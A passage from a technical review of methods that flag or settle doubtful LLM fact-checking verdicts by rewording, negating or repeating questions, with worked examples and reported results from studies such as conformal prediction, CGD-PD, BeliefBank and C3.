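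These results do not show whether MetaQA's approach is better than repetition. In SPUQ, the model gives a new answer each time, while in MetaQA it judges a statement and its negation, which can reveal an answer bias that paraphrased questions do not.

### Asking for reasons on both sides

A verifier's explanations can also indicate uncertainty. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) ask a model to explain a claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the answer should mention Canberra in both explanations, even when told to assume the claim is true.

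The method collects several explanations under each assumption. A separate language model trained to compare texts estimates the probability that two explanations contradict each other. It compares every explanation from one side with every explanation from the other, in both orders, and the method averages the results:

consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

The second score is certainty, which depends on the probabilities that the model gives to the possible words of its verdict. It is normally the difference between the total probability of words that mean "true" and of words that mean "false":

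certainty = |P(true) − P(false)|

Suppose the model gives 85% to "true" and 10% to "false", and the explanations contradict each other with an average probability of 15%. Certainty is then 0.75 and consistency 0.85.

The method makes an exception that can inflate certainty: it sets certainty to 1 if the two most probable words both mean "true" or both mean "false". For example, a model might give 30% to "True", 25% to "true", 24% to "False" and 21% to "false". The totals are 55% for true and 45% for false, a difference of only 0.10, but the exception sets certainty to 1.

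Two thresholds, which the researchers choose after looking at the distribution of scores, then decide what happens to the claim:

| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Return the verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Search for evidence on the point where the explanations conflict most |
| Low | High | Have the model identify what information is missing, then search for it |
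| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

A flag in this system triggers a search instead of a warning to the user. The first route carries the most risk, because a model that has strongly learned a myth will produce answers that support it under both assumptions and get a high consistency score. The system then returns the wrong verdict without searching for evidence.

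Consistency can also mislead when a model follows instructions closely. The model may argue well for whichever side the prompt assigns, so its explanations will conflict even if it can answer correctly. Vague explanations may score high because they avoid contradiction. Wang and colleagues expect hedged explanations about Sydney and Canberra to score lower on consistency, but their formula would lower the score only if the explanations contradicted each other.

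The researchers compared their system with others that search for evidence, including FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. With GPT-4o, their system's F1 for false claims was 0.62 on scientific claims, compared with FIRE's 0.58, and 0.68 on statements that language models had written, compared with 0.63. On HoVER, a set of claims that require combining several pieces of evidence, their system scored 0.76 and FIRE scored 0.66. The scientific and HoVER samples each had fewer than 200 claims, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

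Part of the gain could come from better searching, so Wang and colleagues also ran their method with FIRE's own search tool to isolate the effect of the scores. It still did better than FIRE. When certainty was high and consistency low, searching on the point of conflict beat repeated general searching by 2 to 12 points on all three sets. For low certainty and high consistency, the paper's text and table contradict each other about which kind of search did better.

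Wang and colleagues also combined the two scores into an estimate of confidence by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. They measured the average gap between this estimate and the model's accuracy. The combined estimate was closer to the accuracy than the model's stated confidence was for all 15 pairs of model and data set, but it was still off by 13 to 33 percentage points. Consistency alone was closer than the combined estimate in nine of the 15 pairs, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that combining the scores works best. The explanations may therefore be more informative than the probabilities of "true" and "false".

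### Choosing how often the right label may be missing

The thresholds described so far come from convention or from looking at the scores, and none guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal prediction sets a threshold that guarantees one. It returns a set of labels, such as {true}, {false} or {true, false}, that contains the right label at a rate the user picks in advance. A set with both labels flags the claim as doubtful.

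Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, adapted the method to paraphrases. The simplest version works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. **Collect claims with known answers.** Suppose there are 99 of these calibration claims, separate from any that the researchers used for training.
2. **Score the right label of each claim.** The system estimates the probability of that label for several paraphrases, averages the estimates and subtracts the result from 1. A high score means that the system gave the right answer little support.
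3. **Find the threshold.** Put the 99 scores in order and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. **Build the set for a new claim.** Score both labels in the same way and keep each one that scores 0.6 or less, which means an average probability of at least 40%.

If the new claim gets 70% for "true" and 30% for "false", the set is {true}. If it gets 55% and 45%, the set contains both labels and the system flags the claim.

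The 90% follows from how the scores rank. If the new claim comes from the same source as the calibration claims, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the combined scores. It therefore falls within the first 90 places, at or below the threshold, 90% of the time. This holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, which only makes the method return both labels more often.

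Xin and colleagues tested this on FEVER, the collection of Wikipedia-based claims that Ghosh and colleagues also used. With Qwen3-8B, the sets contained the right label for 94.0% of claims in their original wording, 91.2% when only the test claims were reworded, and 90.5% when all the claims were reworded. A method that used Qwen3-8B's own probabilities for a single wording reached 93.7%, 90.5% and 89.7%, so Xin and colleagues' method was ahead by less than one percentage point in each case.

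The average set in this trial contained 1.000 labels. When the two labels' probabilities add up to 1, one threshold cannot produce both empty sets and sets with two labels, so practically every set must have held exactly one. The coverage figures are therefore the system's accuracy, and the system flagged practically no claims. To get flags, a user would have to set a higher coverage target. At a target of 99%, a system that is right on 94% of claims would have to return both labels for at least 5% of them.

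Rewording also contributed little to the method's main results, which came from multiple-choice questions with six options. Most of the gain came from a small classifier trained to predict the answer from Qwen3-8B's internal activity. With raw probabilities, the sets held 2.89 options on average when only the test questions were reworded. The classifier reduced this to 1.37 without any paraphrases. Adding paraphrases to its training and averaging over six wordings reduced it to 1.33. However, the averaging made the sets more stable, with 16% fewer options entering or leaving a set after rewording.

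### Why 90% coverage is not 90% confidence in one verdict

The promised coverage rate applies to the whole stream of claims and can hide large differences within it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 claims are about everyday matters and 200 about medicine. If the sets contain the right label for 95% of the everyday claims but only 70% of the medical ones, coverage is still 90% overall. Xin and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts the threshold for groups of similar questions. This can narrow such differences, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for an individual claim.

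Coverage also differs from accuracy on the claims that aren't flagged. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so every flagged claim counts as covered. If a system flags 300 of 1,000 claims and reaches 90% coverage, then 600 of the other 700 verdicts are correct, an accuracy of only 86%.

The guarantee also depends on wording, because the argument about ranks doesn't apply directly when users word their claims differently from the calibration claims. Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if paraphrasing a reworded claim produces the same wordings, with the same frequencies, as paraphrasing the original. Real rewordings may not meet this condition. When only the test questions were reworded, a simpler method that averaged raw probabilities over paraphrases covered 85% of general-knowledge questions instead of 90%.

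### The cost of flagging

The methods need different kinds of access and miss different errors. The token counts in the table are for GPT-4o in the trial by Yang and colleagues, the times for SAC3 come from Gupta and colleagues, and the last cost comes from Xin and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Answers only | 18 times the tokens of one answer | Those that the model repeats |
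| MetaQA | Answers only | 15 times the tokens of one answer | Those that survive most rewordings |
| SAC3 without a second model | Answers only | 15 or 29 seconds per question, depending on the model | Those that survive rewording the question |
| Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency | Word probabilities, a model that detects contradictions, a search engine | Varies with the amount of searching | False beliefs that the model defends from both sides |
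| Paraphrase-aware conformal prediction | The model's internal activity, claims with known answers | 23 to 83 times the processing time of one wording | Wrong labels with high probability across wordings |

Many commercial models do not provide word probabilities or internal activity, so the last two methods cannot be used on them in their standard form. Xin and colleagues tried a version of their method that needs only probabilities for the answer options, but its coverage fell to 88–89% on three of five data sets.

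Checking the flagged claims can cost more than running the method. Return to the 1,000 answers of which 200 are wrong, and suppose that a person can check an answer for $4 and always finds the error. The total cost, including the harm from errors that nobody finds, depends on how much an error costs:

| Policy | If an error costs $20 | If an error costs $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $4,000 | $8,000 |
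| Check the 144 answers that MetaQA flags | $2,556 | $4,536 |
| Check everything | $4,000 | $4,000 |

When an error costs $20, the flags save money. At $40, the 99 errors that MetaQA misses cost so much that checking every claim is cheaper. Flags are therefore least useful where errors are most expensive, unless very few of the unflagged claims are wrong.

Some flags scored as false alarms still catch real errors. Gupta and colleagues describe a model that correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952. Their method, which asks a separate question about each name, date or number in an answer, flagged the response because of the date. The benchmark counted the flag as a false alarm because the question was only about the name, but the date was wrong by more than 60 years.

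Flags also become less precise as models improve. In the example of 1,000 answers, MetaQA wrongly flags 43 of the 800 correct ones, or about 5%. Suppose a better model gets only 20 answers wrong, and the method's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. It would then flag 10 wrong answers and 53 correct ones, and a reviewer would check about six flagged answers for each error found.

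## Methods that combine the answers into one verdict

A system can flag a doubtful claim and pass it to a person or a search engine. If neither is available, the system has to settle the disagreement between its answers itself. Some methods only count votes, while others search for the best set of verdicts on hundreds of related statements at once.

### Three rules on one set of answers

Suppose a verifier judges the false claim that bats are blind in five versions and gives a probability of "yes" for each:

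| Version | Question | Probability of "yes" | Implied probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Is it true that bats are blind? | 60% | 60% |
| Paraphrase | Is it true that bats cannot see? | 55% | 55% |
| Paraphrase | Is it true that bats have no sight? | 60% | 60% |
| Negation | Is this true: it is not the case that bats are blind? | 90% | 10% |
| Opposite framing | Is it false that bats are blind? | 80% | 20% |

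A majority vote wrongly returns "true" by three to two because it gives the barely positive answers to the first three questions the same weight as the confident answers to the last two.

Averaging the log-odds takes confidence into account. The five values are +0.41, +0.20, +0.41, −2.20 and −1.39. Their average is −0.51, a probability of 37%, so the verdict is "false". Some answer bias remains because three questions affirm the claim and only two deny it. To cancel the bias, the system can average the log-odds for the affirming and denying questions separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages, which gives 33%.

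This rule fails when the verifier is confident for a bad reason. Suppose the verifier gives a true claim a probability of 80% in each of three affirmative wordings, but misreads the only negation and gives it 99.5%. The midpoint then puts the claim's probability at 12%, while a majority vote would correctly accept the claim, three to one.

A third rule returns a verdict only when the claim and its negation get opposite answers. Here the verifier accepts both, so the rule returns no verdict and the system has to take a further step.

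### Averaging in practice

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also average over rewordings in *Truth in Contrast*, but they measure the probability of the claim's text instead of asking the model whether the claim is true. They compute the text's log-probability after a phrase that introduces a factual statement and after one that introduces a false statement, then average the difference over five reworded pairs of phrases. An unusual word in the claim lowers both log-probabilities, so the subtraction largely removes its effect.

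On 48,680 statements in eight languages, the method's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the best of nine other scores. It was no better at separating true statements from false ones. Its average AUROC was 68.9%, while a score based on the model's probabilities of "true" and "false" reached 69.4%.

Confidence matched accuracy best where the score was least informative. In English, the AUROC was 77.8% and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.8 points. In Hindi, the AUROC was only 58.1%, but the gap was 6.0 points. A score that stays near 50% has a small gap if about half the statements are true, even though it does little to show which ones are true.

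Averaging also works for free-text answers. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) combines the model's probabilities for each next word across several rewordings of a prompt to produce one answer. This takes more computation because the model has to process every rewording.

### CGD-PD: a further step when the two sides disagree

CGD-PD, the method by Huang and colleagues, starts from the rule that both sides must agree. The name stands for Consistency-Guided Decoding with Proof-Driven Disambiguation. The model receives a set of premises and a hypothesis, and must say whether the premises make the hypothesis true, make it false or leave it unknown. The method then works as follows:

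1. The model classifies the hypothesis and its negation in separate calls. If one is "true" and the other "false", CGD-PD accepts the pair and stops.
2. If an answer is "unknown", CGD-PD asks that question again. The new prompt allows "unknown" only if neither side follows from the premises, and asks the model to name the missing fact.
3. If the answers are now opposite, CGD-PD accepts them. If one side is still "unknown", CGD-PD uses the definite answer from the other side.
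4. If both sides are still "unknown", the model answers two yes/no questions: whether the premises prove the hypothesis, and whether they prove its negation. One yes and one no settle the verdict. Any other combination leaves it at "unknown".
5. If both sides have definite answers that contradict each other, a final prompt shows the model the two answers and asks for one verdict.

The claim about bats would go straight to the last step, because the verifier accepted both the claim and its negation. That step adds no evidence, so the model must resolve the contradiction with the same knowledge that produced it.

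Huang and colleagues tested CGD-PD on the 204 logic problems mentioned earlier, from the FOLIO collection. They supplied the premises and hypotheses as logical formulas, so putting "NOT:" in front of a hypothesis negated it exactly.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Accuracy of "true" and "false" answers | Definite problems answered "unknown" | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single question | 63.7% | 79.3% | 41.5% | 1 |
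| GPT-5.2 | CGD-PD | 68.1% | 83.0% | 36.3% | 4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single question | 42.2% | 60.0% | 72.6% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CGD-PD | 49.0% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 4.91 |

The gains are 9 more correct answers for GPT-5.2 and 14 for Claude. Claude got 22 more right on problems with a definite answer but 8 fewer on problems where the correct answer was "unknown". Claude's starting score was also low, given that always answering "unknown" would have scored 34%.

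The paper describes two calls as the common case, but more than half of the problems needed six calls with either model. This makes it important to compare the method with asking the original question four or five times, which Huang and colleagues did not do. They acknowledge this and limit their claims to reliability.

On 500 training problems with GPT-5.2, asking a single question per problem scored 63.2%. One earlier version of the method, which used three calls, also scored 63.2%. Another earlier version scored 65.4%, and the final method scored 68.2% with an average of 3.85 calls. Extra calls alone were therefore not enough, and the rule for combining the answers mattered. But no test removed one step from the final method, so the gain could come from the negation, from the prompt that discourages "unknown", or partly from asking again.

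The paper's examples make the last possibility plausible. In one, the hypothesis is that the Picuris Mountains are in New Mexico. GPT-5.2 answered "true" when asked once. In the CGD-PD run, it answered "unknown" to the same hypothesis and "true" to its negation, so the method returned "false", which matched the answer key. Part of the correction therefore came from a change in the answer to the original question. The Picuris Mountains are in fact in New Mexico, so the example also shows that these verdicts concern only what follows from the premises.

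### Finding the least costly consistent set

A claim also has logical links to statements other than its negation. If a pine is a tree, it is a plant, and if it is a plant, it is not a vertebrate. Three methods from 2021 and 2022 use such links to correct individual answers. They set a penalty for overturning each answer and another for breaking each link. A program called a weighted MaxSAT solver then searches for the set of verdicts with the lowest total penalty.

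The pine example comes from *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), where the model accepted that a pine is a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. For illustration, suppose the weights are 0.9 for "tree", 0.7 for "plant" and 0.8 for "vertebrate", and each broken link adds a penalty of 1.

| Verdicts | Overturned answers | Broken links | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
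| Reject "vertebrate" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reject "plant" | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Reject "plant" and "tree" | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The solver correctly rejects "vertebrate". Without the third statement, it would have rejected "plant", which has a lower weight than "vertebrate".

The same procedure can spread an error. Suppose a model wrongly accepts that a whale is a fish, with a weight of 0.95. It also correctly accepts that a whale is a mammal (weight 0.5) and denies that a whale has gills (weight 0.4). The first answer conflicts with the other two, because fish are not mammals and have gills.

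| Verdicts | Overturned answers | Broken links | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three answers | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reject "fish" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Reject "mammal" and accept "gills" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The cheapest solution keeps the error and overturns both right answers. The verdicts are now fully consistent, and all three are wrong.

Many weak links can also combine to produce an error. Kassner and colleagues' model correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" as false, but the solver reversed this. Rats have tails, catch mice and share other traits with cats, and the links from these traits together outweighed a strong rule against the conclusion.

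### What the solvers achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 simple facts about 85 animals and plants, using Macaw, a question-answering model now long out of date. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1 from 0.69 to 0.86. Giving the model relevant earlier answers before each new question brought F1 to 0.87.

These conditions suited the method. The model accepted about 98% of the true statements but also many absurd ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", and the links could expose many of these errors. The links came from existing databases, and the researchers manually checked the rules about which statements follow from others. They also used the links to fill in much of the answer key, so part of the gain in accuracy comes from how they built the test.

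ConCoRD does not need links prepared in advance. It uses a second model to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*). In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia, and its most likely answer to both questions is Tbilisi. These answers conflict, so the best combination changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second choice.

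ConCoRD weights each answer by its odds, so a 90% probability gives a weight of 9 and a 50% probability gives a weight of 1. A separate setting determines how much the original answers count compared with the links. At one extreme the system returns the model's answers unchanged, and at the other it considers only consistency. Mitchell and colleagues chose this setting using questions whose answers they knew, so the method still relies partly on an answer key.

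On the BeliefBank facts, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.83 to 0.91 for the smaller version of Macaw and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the larger one. When the researchers ran the solver with BeliefBank's prepared links instead of the estimated links, the smaller version's answers were slightly more consistent (93.4% against 92.0%) but less accurate (F1 of 0.86 against 0.91).

Maieutic prompting has the model produce the related statements itself. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, ask GPT-3 to explain why a claim is true and why it is false, and then to do the same for its explanations. The method keeps only branches that end in an explanation on which the model is consistent, accepting it and rejecting its negation or the reverse. The weight of such an explanation E is

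weight = [P(E) − P(¬E)] / [P(E) + P(¬E)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to "true". An explanation with 90% against 10% for its negation has a weight of 0.8. At 90% against 80%, the weight would be only 0.06, and the method would not rely on the explanation because the model accepts both sides.

On CREAK, a set of claims that test factual knowledge and common sense, maieutic prompting was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a majority vote over 20 sampled explanations. On two sets of common-sense questions, maieutic prompting led by 11.1 and 8.7 points.

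The comparison is not quite equal. Maieutic prompting generates at most 18 explanations, but it also checks explanations and their negations and uses a second model to find contradictions. Without the second model, accuracy on one of the common-sense sets fell from 72.5% to 65.6%, still higher than the vote's 61.4%.

All these methods are limited by the computation they require. Cheng and colleagues point out that checking whether A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C requires examining statements in groups of three, and 100 statements form 161,700 such groups. They also note that most methods enforce only one kind of consistency, and that improving one kind does not necessarily improve the others.

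### Repairing inconsistent relations

Later work on repairing inconsistent answers shows more directly when making them consistent also makes them correct. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models about the order of dates, the relative positions of places and family relationships. A model contradicts itself if it puts A before B, B before C and C before A.

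Lin and colleagues tried two ways to fix this. The first finds loops like this one and reverses relations until a single order remains. The second places the objects on a line and moves them step by step to fit as many of the model's answers as possible.

To test the second repair, they took the true relations between US states and reversed some at random. The repair recovered the order almost perfectly when there were few errors, but its error rate rose as they reversed more relations. Random errors are easy to repair, though, because the correct relations around them contradict them. If a model consistently places one event too early, its answers still form a consistent order, so the repair leaves the mistake in place.

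### Does rewording add anything to asking again?

All these methods use several model calls, so a fair test compares them with the simplest way to use the same compute, which is to ask the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested seven methods with two small models. None beat repeated sampling at equal compute, and in six of the 28 comparisons the method did significantly worse.

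*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* provides a baseline for fact-checking, using 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. For each claim, every method received the same passages and could not search for more. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, judged each claim once, and then five times with the same prompt but the passages in a different order.

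| | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 186 | 196 |
| Calls per claim | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Tokens per claim | 3,754 | 18,678 |

The vote corrected 17 wrong verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). A more complex system, in which models argued for and against the claim and another model checked their evidence, did no better. When its findings replaced the single verdict on every claim where it reached a finding, the total number of correct verdicts was 195.

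Repeating the check doesn't always help. In an earlier trial by the same researchers that used retrieved web pages, a vote over eight verdicts was right on 48 of 100 claims, while a single verdict was right on 50.

Paraphrasing a prompt could work better or worse than repeating it, for a reason that *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) explains in a study of robots that follow written instructions. Repeating a prompt averages out random variation but keeps any bias the wording causes. Paraphrasing replaces that bias with the average bias of the paraphrases. If the original wording shifts the log-odds of "yes" by +1, paraphrases with shifts of +2, −1, 0 and +1 reduce the bias to +0.5, but paraphrases with shifts of +2, +1, +3 and +2 double it. In the robot experiments, the paraphrases' biases did not cancel.

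Direct comparisons at equal cost are rare, and no published one appears to use fact-checking claims. The clearest comes from mathematics. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, collected 40 answers to each problem and took the most common. They put all 40 questions in the original wording, in a single paraphrase, or spread evenly over eight paraphrases. The results for GPT-3.5 on four sets of problems were:

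| Wording of the 40 questions | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| One paraphrase | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| Eight paraphrases | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% |

On every dataset, the model did worse with a single paraphrase than with the original wording, so the gain of 0.5 to 3 points came from using several paraphrases, not from clearer wording. With eight paraphrases, the model solved about 14 more of the GSM8K problems that were hard for it in the original wording, but about 5 fewer of the others.

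The advantage may be smaller in practice. Each set had at most 300 problems, so some of the gains could be due to chance, and Zhou and colleagues did not count the computation needed to write the paraphrases. With GPT-4 and a refined way of paraphrasing, the method solved 328 of 400 problems, compared with 320 for repetition. *RM-PoT* (2025) also keeps the number of answers fixed while varying the wording, but it too deals with mathematics.

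The results from factual questions are less encouraging. When Faghih and colleagues took the majority answer across rewordings of SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, rewording a question detected errors about as well as repeating it. Neither test included negations, which, unlike repetition, can cancel a bias toward one answer.

A direct test would give the same claims to the same verifier under three conditions with equal token budgets: repetition, paraphrases, and a mixture of paraphrases and negations. It would need many claims to detect a small difference in accuracy. In the AVeriTeC study, the single verdict was right and the vote wrong, or the reverse, on 8% of claims. At that rate, a test with 300 claims can reliably detect a difference of 4.6 percentage points, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 1,600 claims.

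## Whether agreement across wordings tracks accuracy

Combining several answers is only worthwhile if agreement between them is evidence that they are right. Researchers have tested this in three ways. Some compare models and ask whether the more consistent ones are more accurate. Others take one model and check whether its stable answers are right more often than its unstable ones. A few make a model's answers agree and measure whether accuracy improves. A positive result on one of these tests does not imply a positive result on the others. For example, a model with more knowledge may be both more consistent and more accurate than a model with less, but forcing the less knowledgeable model to repeat its first answer would not add to its knowledge.

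### Comparing models on reworded questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, a model chose the same option in all six wordings for roughly 70–85% of the questions.

The researchers then compared this share with accuracy, treating each model on each benchmark as one data point. More consistent models tended to be more accurate among those with more than 15 billion parameters (correlation 0.79), but less accurate among smaller models (correlation −0.51).

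Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but add that this does not explain why the models that repeat their answers most are also wrong most often. Their accuracy figures suggest that some models may always pick the same option, such as the first, whatever the question. On each of the six benchmarks, six of the small models have the same score to within one percentage point (22% on the first, 25% on the second and so on). This would happen if all six always picked the same option, because their accuracy would then equal the share of questions for which that option is right.

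Such a model is perfectly consistent, but only about a quarter of its answers are right. A model that guessed at random for each wording would be equally accurate, but it would choose the same option in all six wordings for only about one question in 1,000. Without the six models, the negative correlation would probably be weaker. The correlation is therefore better evidence of answer bias than of a general tendency for consistent models to be wrong.

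The positive correlation among larger models is partly mathematical. A model that is right on 95% of questions in each of six wordings can be wrong in one or more wordings on at most 30% of the questions, so it must give the same right answer in all six on at least 70%. All the larger models also averaged at least 72% across the benchmarks, so none of them answered without regard to the questions.

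Raw agreement partly measures accuracy even when two answers share no errors beyond chance. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* avoids it for this reason when comparing fact-checking procedures. The study instead uses a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of claims on which both verdicts are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the share predicted from their accuracy alone. For two equally accurate answers, the statistic equals the error correlation r used earlier. It can show whether a model is more consistent than its accuracy implies, but only on claims that have an answer key.

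### Ten checks on forecasts

Forecasting is a good test of whether consistency can substitute for accuracy, because nobody has the answers when the model makes its predictions. Paleka and colleagues measured how badly eight models violated ten logical rules, mostly testing each model with and without written reasoning. They compared the violations with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and the actual outcomes. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

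One set of questions came from forecasting websites, and a model generated the other from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations also made larger errors. "Chained conditional probability" extends the conditional check to three events.

| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
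|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional probability | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, forecasters that handled negation more consistently were, if anything, less accurate. A second measure of violations gave 0.67 and −0.13 for negation, so the contrast does not depend on the arbitrage formula.

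Chance could still explain much of the difference between the correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Eight models with and without written reasoning make only about 15 forecasters, so the 95% intervals are wide: about 0.13 to 0.85 for the first correlation and about −0.74 to 0.19 for the second, which overlap slightly. For the conditional-probability check on the website questions, even the lower end of the interval is about 0.77.

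The conditional checks may track accuracy better because a forecaster cannot pass them by always answering 50%, as it can with the negation and paraphrase checks. It has to judge how one event affects the chance of another, which is also part of forecasting well.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may just be better at everything, so they also compared the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, a little lower than for the ten checks combined. This is the best evidence that consistency can help to rank models, because the combined checks need no answer key and still tracked the Brier scores about as well as MMLU did. But most of that success came from checks other than rewording and negating a single question.

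Earlier work on paraphrases had found less of a link between consistency and accuracy. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022) compared the two for GPT-3 and a series of small models from Meta, using paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions. Three volunteers also labeled 903 pairs of answers so that the researchers could compare their automatic consistency scores with human judgments.

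In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) had a model write four paraphrases of each TruthfulQA question and tested models including Llama 2 13B. Paleka and colleagues summarize the result as little to no correlation between consistency and accuracy. The choice of questions may explain this, since a model that has learned a myth can repeat it however the question is worded. The models are also old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

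### Stable and unstable answers from one model

A fact-checker usually has one verifier and wants to know which of its verdicts to trust. The fact-checker therefore needs to know whether the verifier is right more often on claims where its verdicts are consistent across wordings. Comparisons between models are of little use for this.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether agreement tracks accuracy on 16 models and six benchmarks, with ten more models on one of the benchmarks. Their main method, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), keeps the question's wording and puts a neutral sentence before it that is on topic but doesn't help with the answer. For example, before a question about which record the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the prompt might say that artists can release records at any point in their careers.

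The model answers the original question 30 times and the versions with added sentences 30 times. The score is

C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

where the distance runs from 0 to 1. This differs from ordinary agreement. A verifier that answered "true" half the time both with and without the added sentences would have a distance of zero and a perfect score, although its verdicts were guesses. C3 measures whether context changes the mix of answers, and a mix can stay the same while the individual answers vary.

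Wu and colleagues checked that the added sentences were neutral by comparing accuracy with and without them on statistics questions. The differences centered near zero for all 26 models. Another model, which saw only the added sentences, assigned about 96% of them to the right subject area.

The researchers compared C3 with two kinds of ordinary agreement, one between repeated answers to the same prompt and one between answers to paraphrases. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

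| Questions | Added context (C3) | Repetition | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 91.7% | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| Biographical facts (FActScore) | 87.3% | 85.8% | 82.8% |
| Programming | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Common sense | 72.2% | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| High-school statistics | 59.7% | 57.7% | 54.7% |

The last column shows most directly that answers were more likely to be right when they agreed across paraphrases. This held on all six benchmarks, though only barely on statistics. But paraphrasing was slightly less informative than repetition on every benchmark, by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the meaning, a problem that added sentences avoid because they leave the original question intact. None of the methods included negations, so the results don't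 show whether negations would add information.

The signal was stronger in more capable models. On the statistics questions, the AUROC of C3 was 79% for Llama 3.1 405B and 75% for GPT-4.1, but about 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, which is no better than guessing.

Even when AUROC is high, most of the stable answers can be wrong. On SimpleQA, the models got most questions wrong, and ranking their answers from most to least stable by C3 gave an average precision of only 39%. Average precision summarizes the share of right answers found while working down the ranking. Ranking by the models' reported confidence gave 15%. Stability helped considerably, but a user who accepted the answers it favored would still have accepted many wrong ones.

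A user also cannot read the level of agreement as a probability of being right. On SimpleQA, the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 41 percentage points for paraphrases and 39 for repetition. C3 reduced the gap to 17 points.

Unstable answers can be correct. Faghih and colleagues found even more instability than their mismatch rates showed when they looked only at questions a model had answered correctly in the original wording. A system that rejects every unstable answer therefore discards some correct ones.

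### Repeated runs of an agent

Repeated runs of the same question help separate stability from difficulty, although they do not show the effect of wording. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026), four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The models worked as agents, carrying out the task in several steps with tools, and could search for documents, retrieve them and give an answer.

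Mehta measured stability by counting the different action sequences in a question's ten runs. Questions with at most two sequences counted as stable, and those with at least four counted as unstable.

| Model | Correct when stable | Correct when unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

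Easy questions alone could produce this pattern, since an agent tends to handle them correctly and in the same way each time. Mehta therefore divided the questions by the four models' average accuracy. On the easy questions, three models were still 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate when their behavior was stable, while Claude's accuracy did not differ. The relationship remained significant for the same three models after a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

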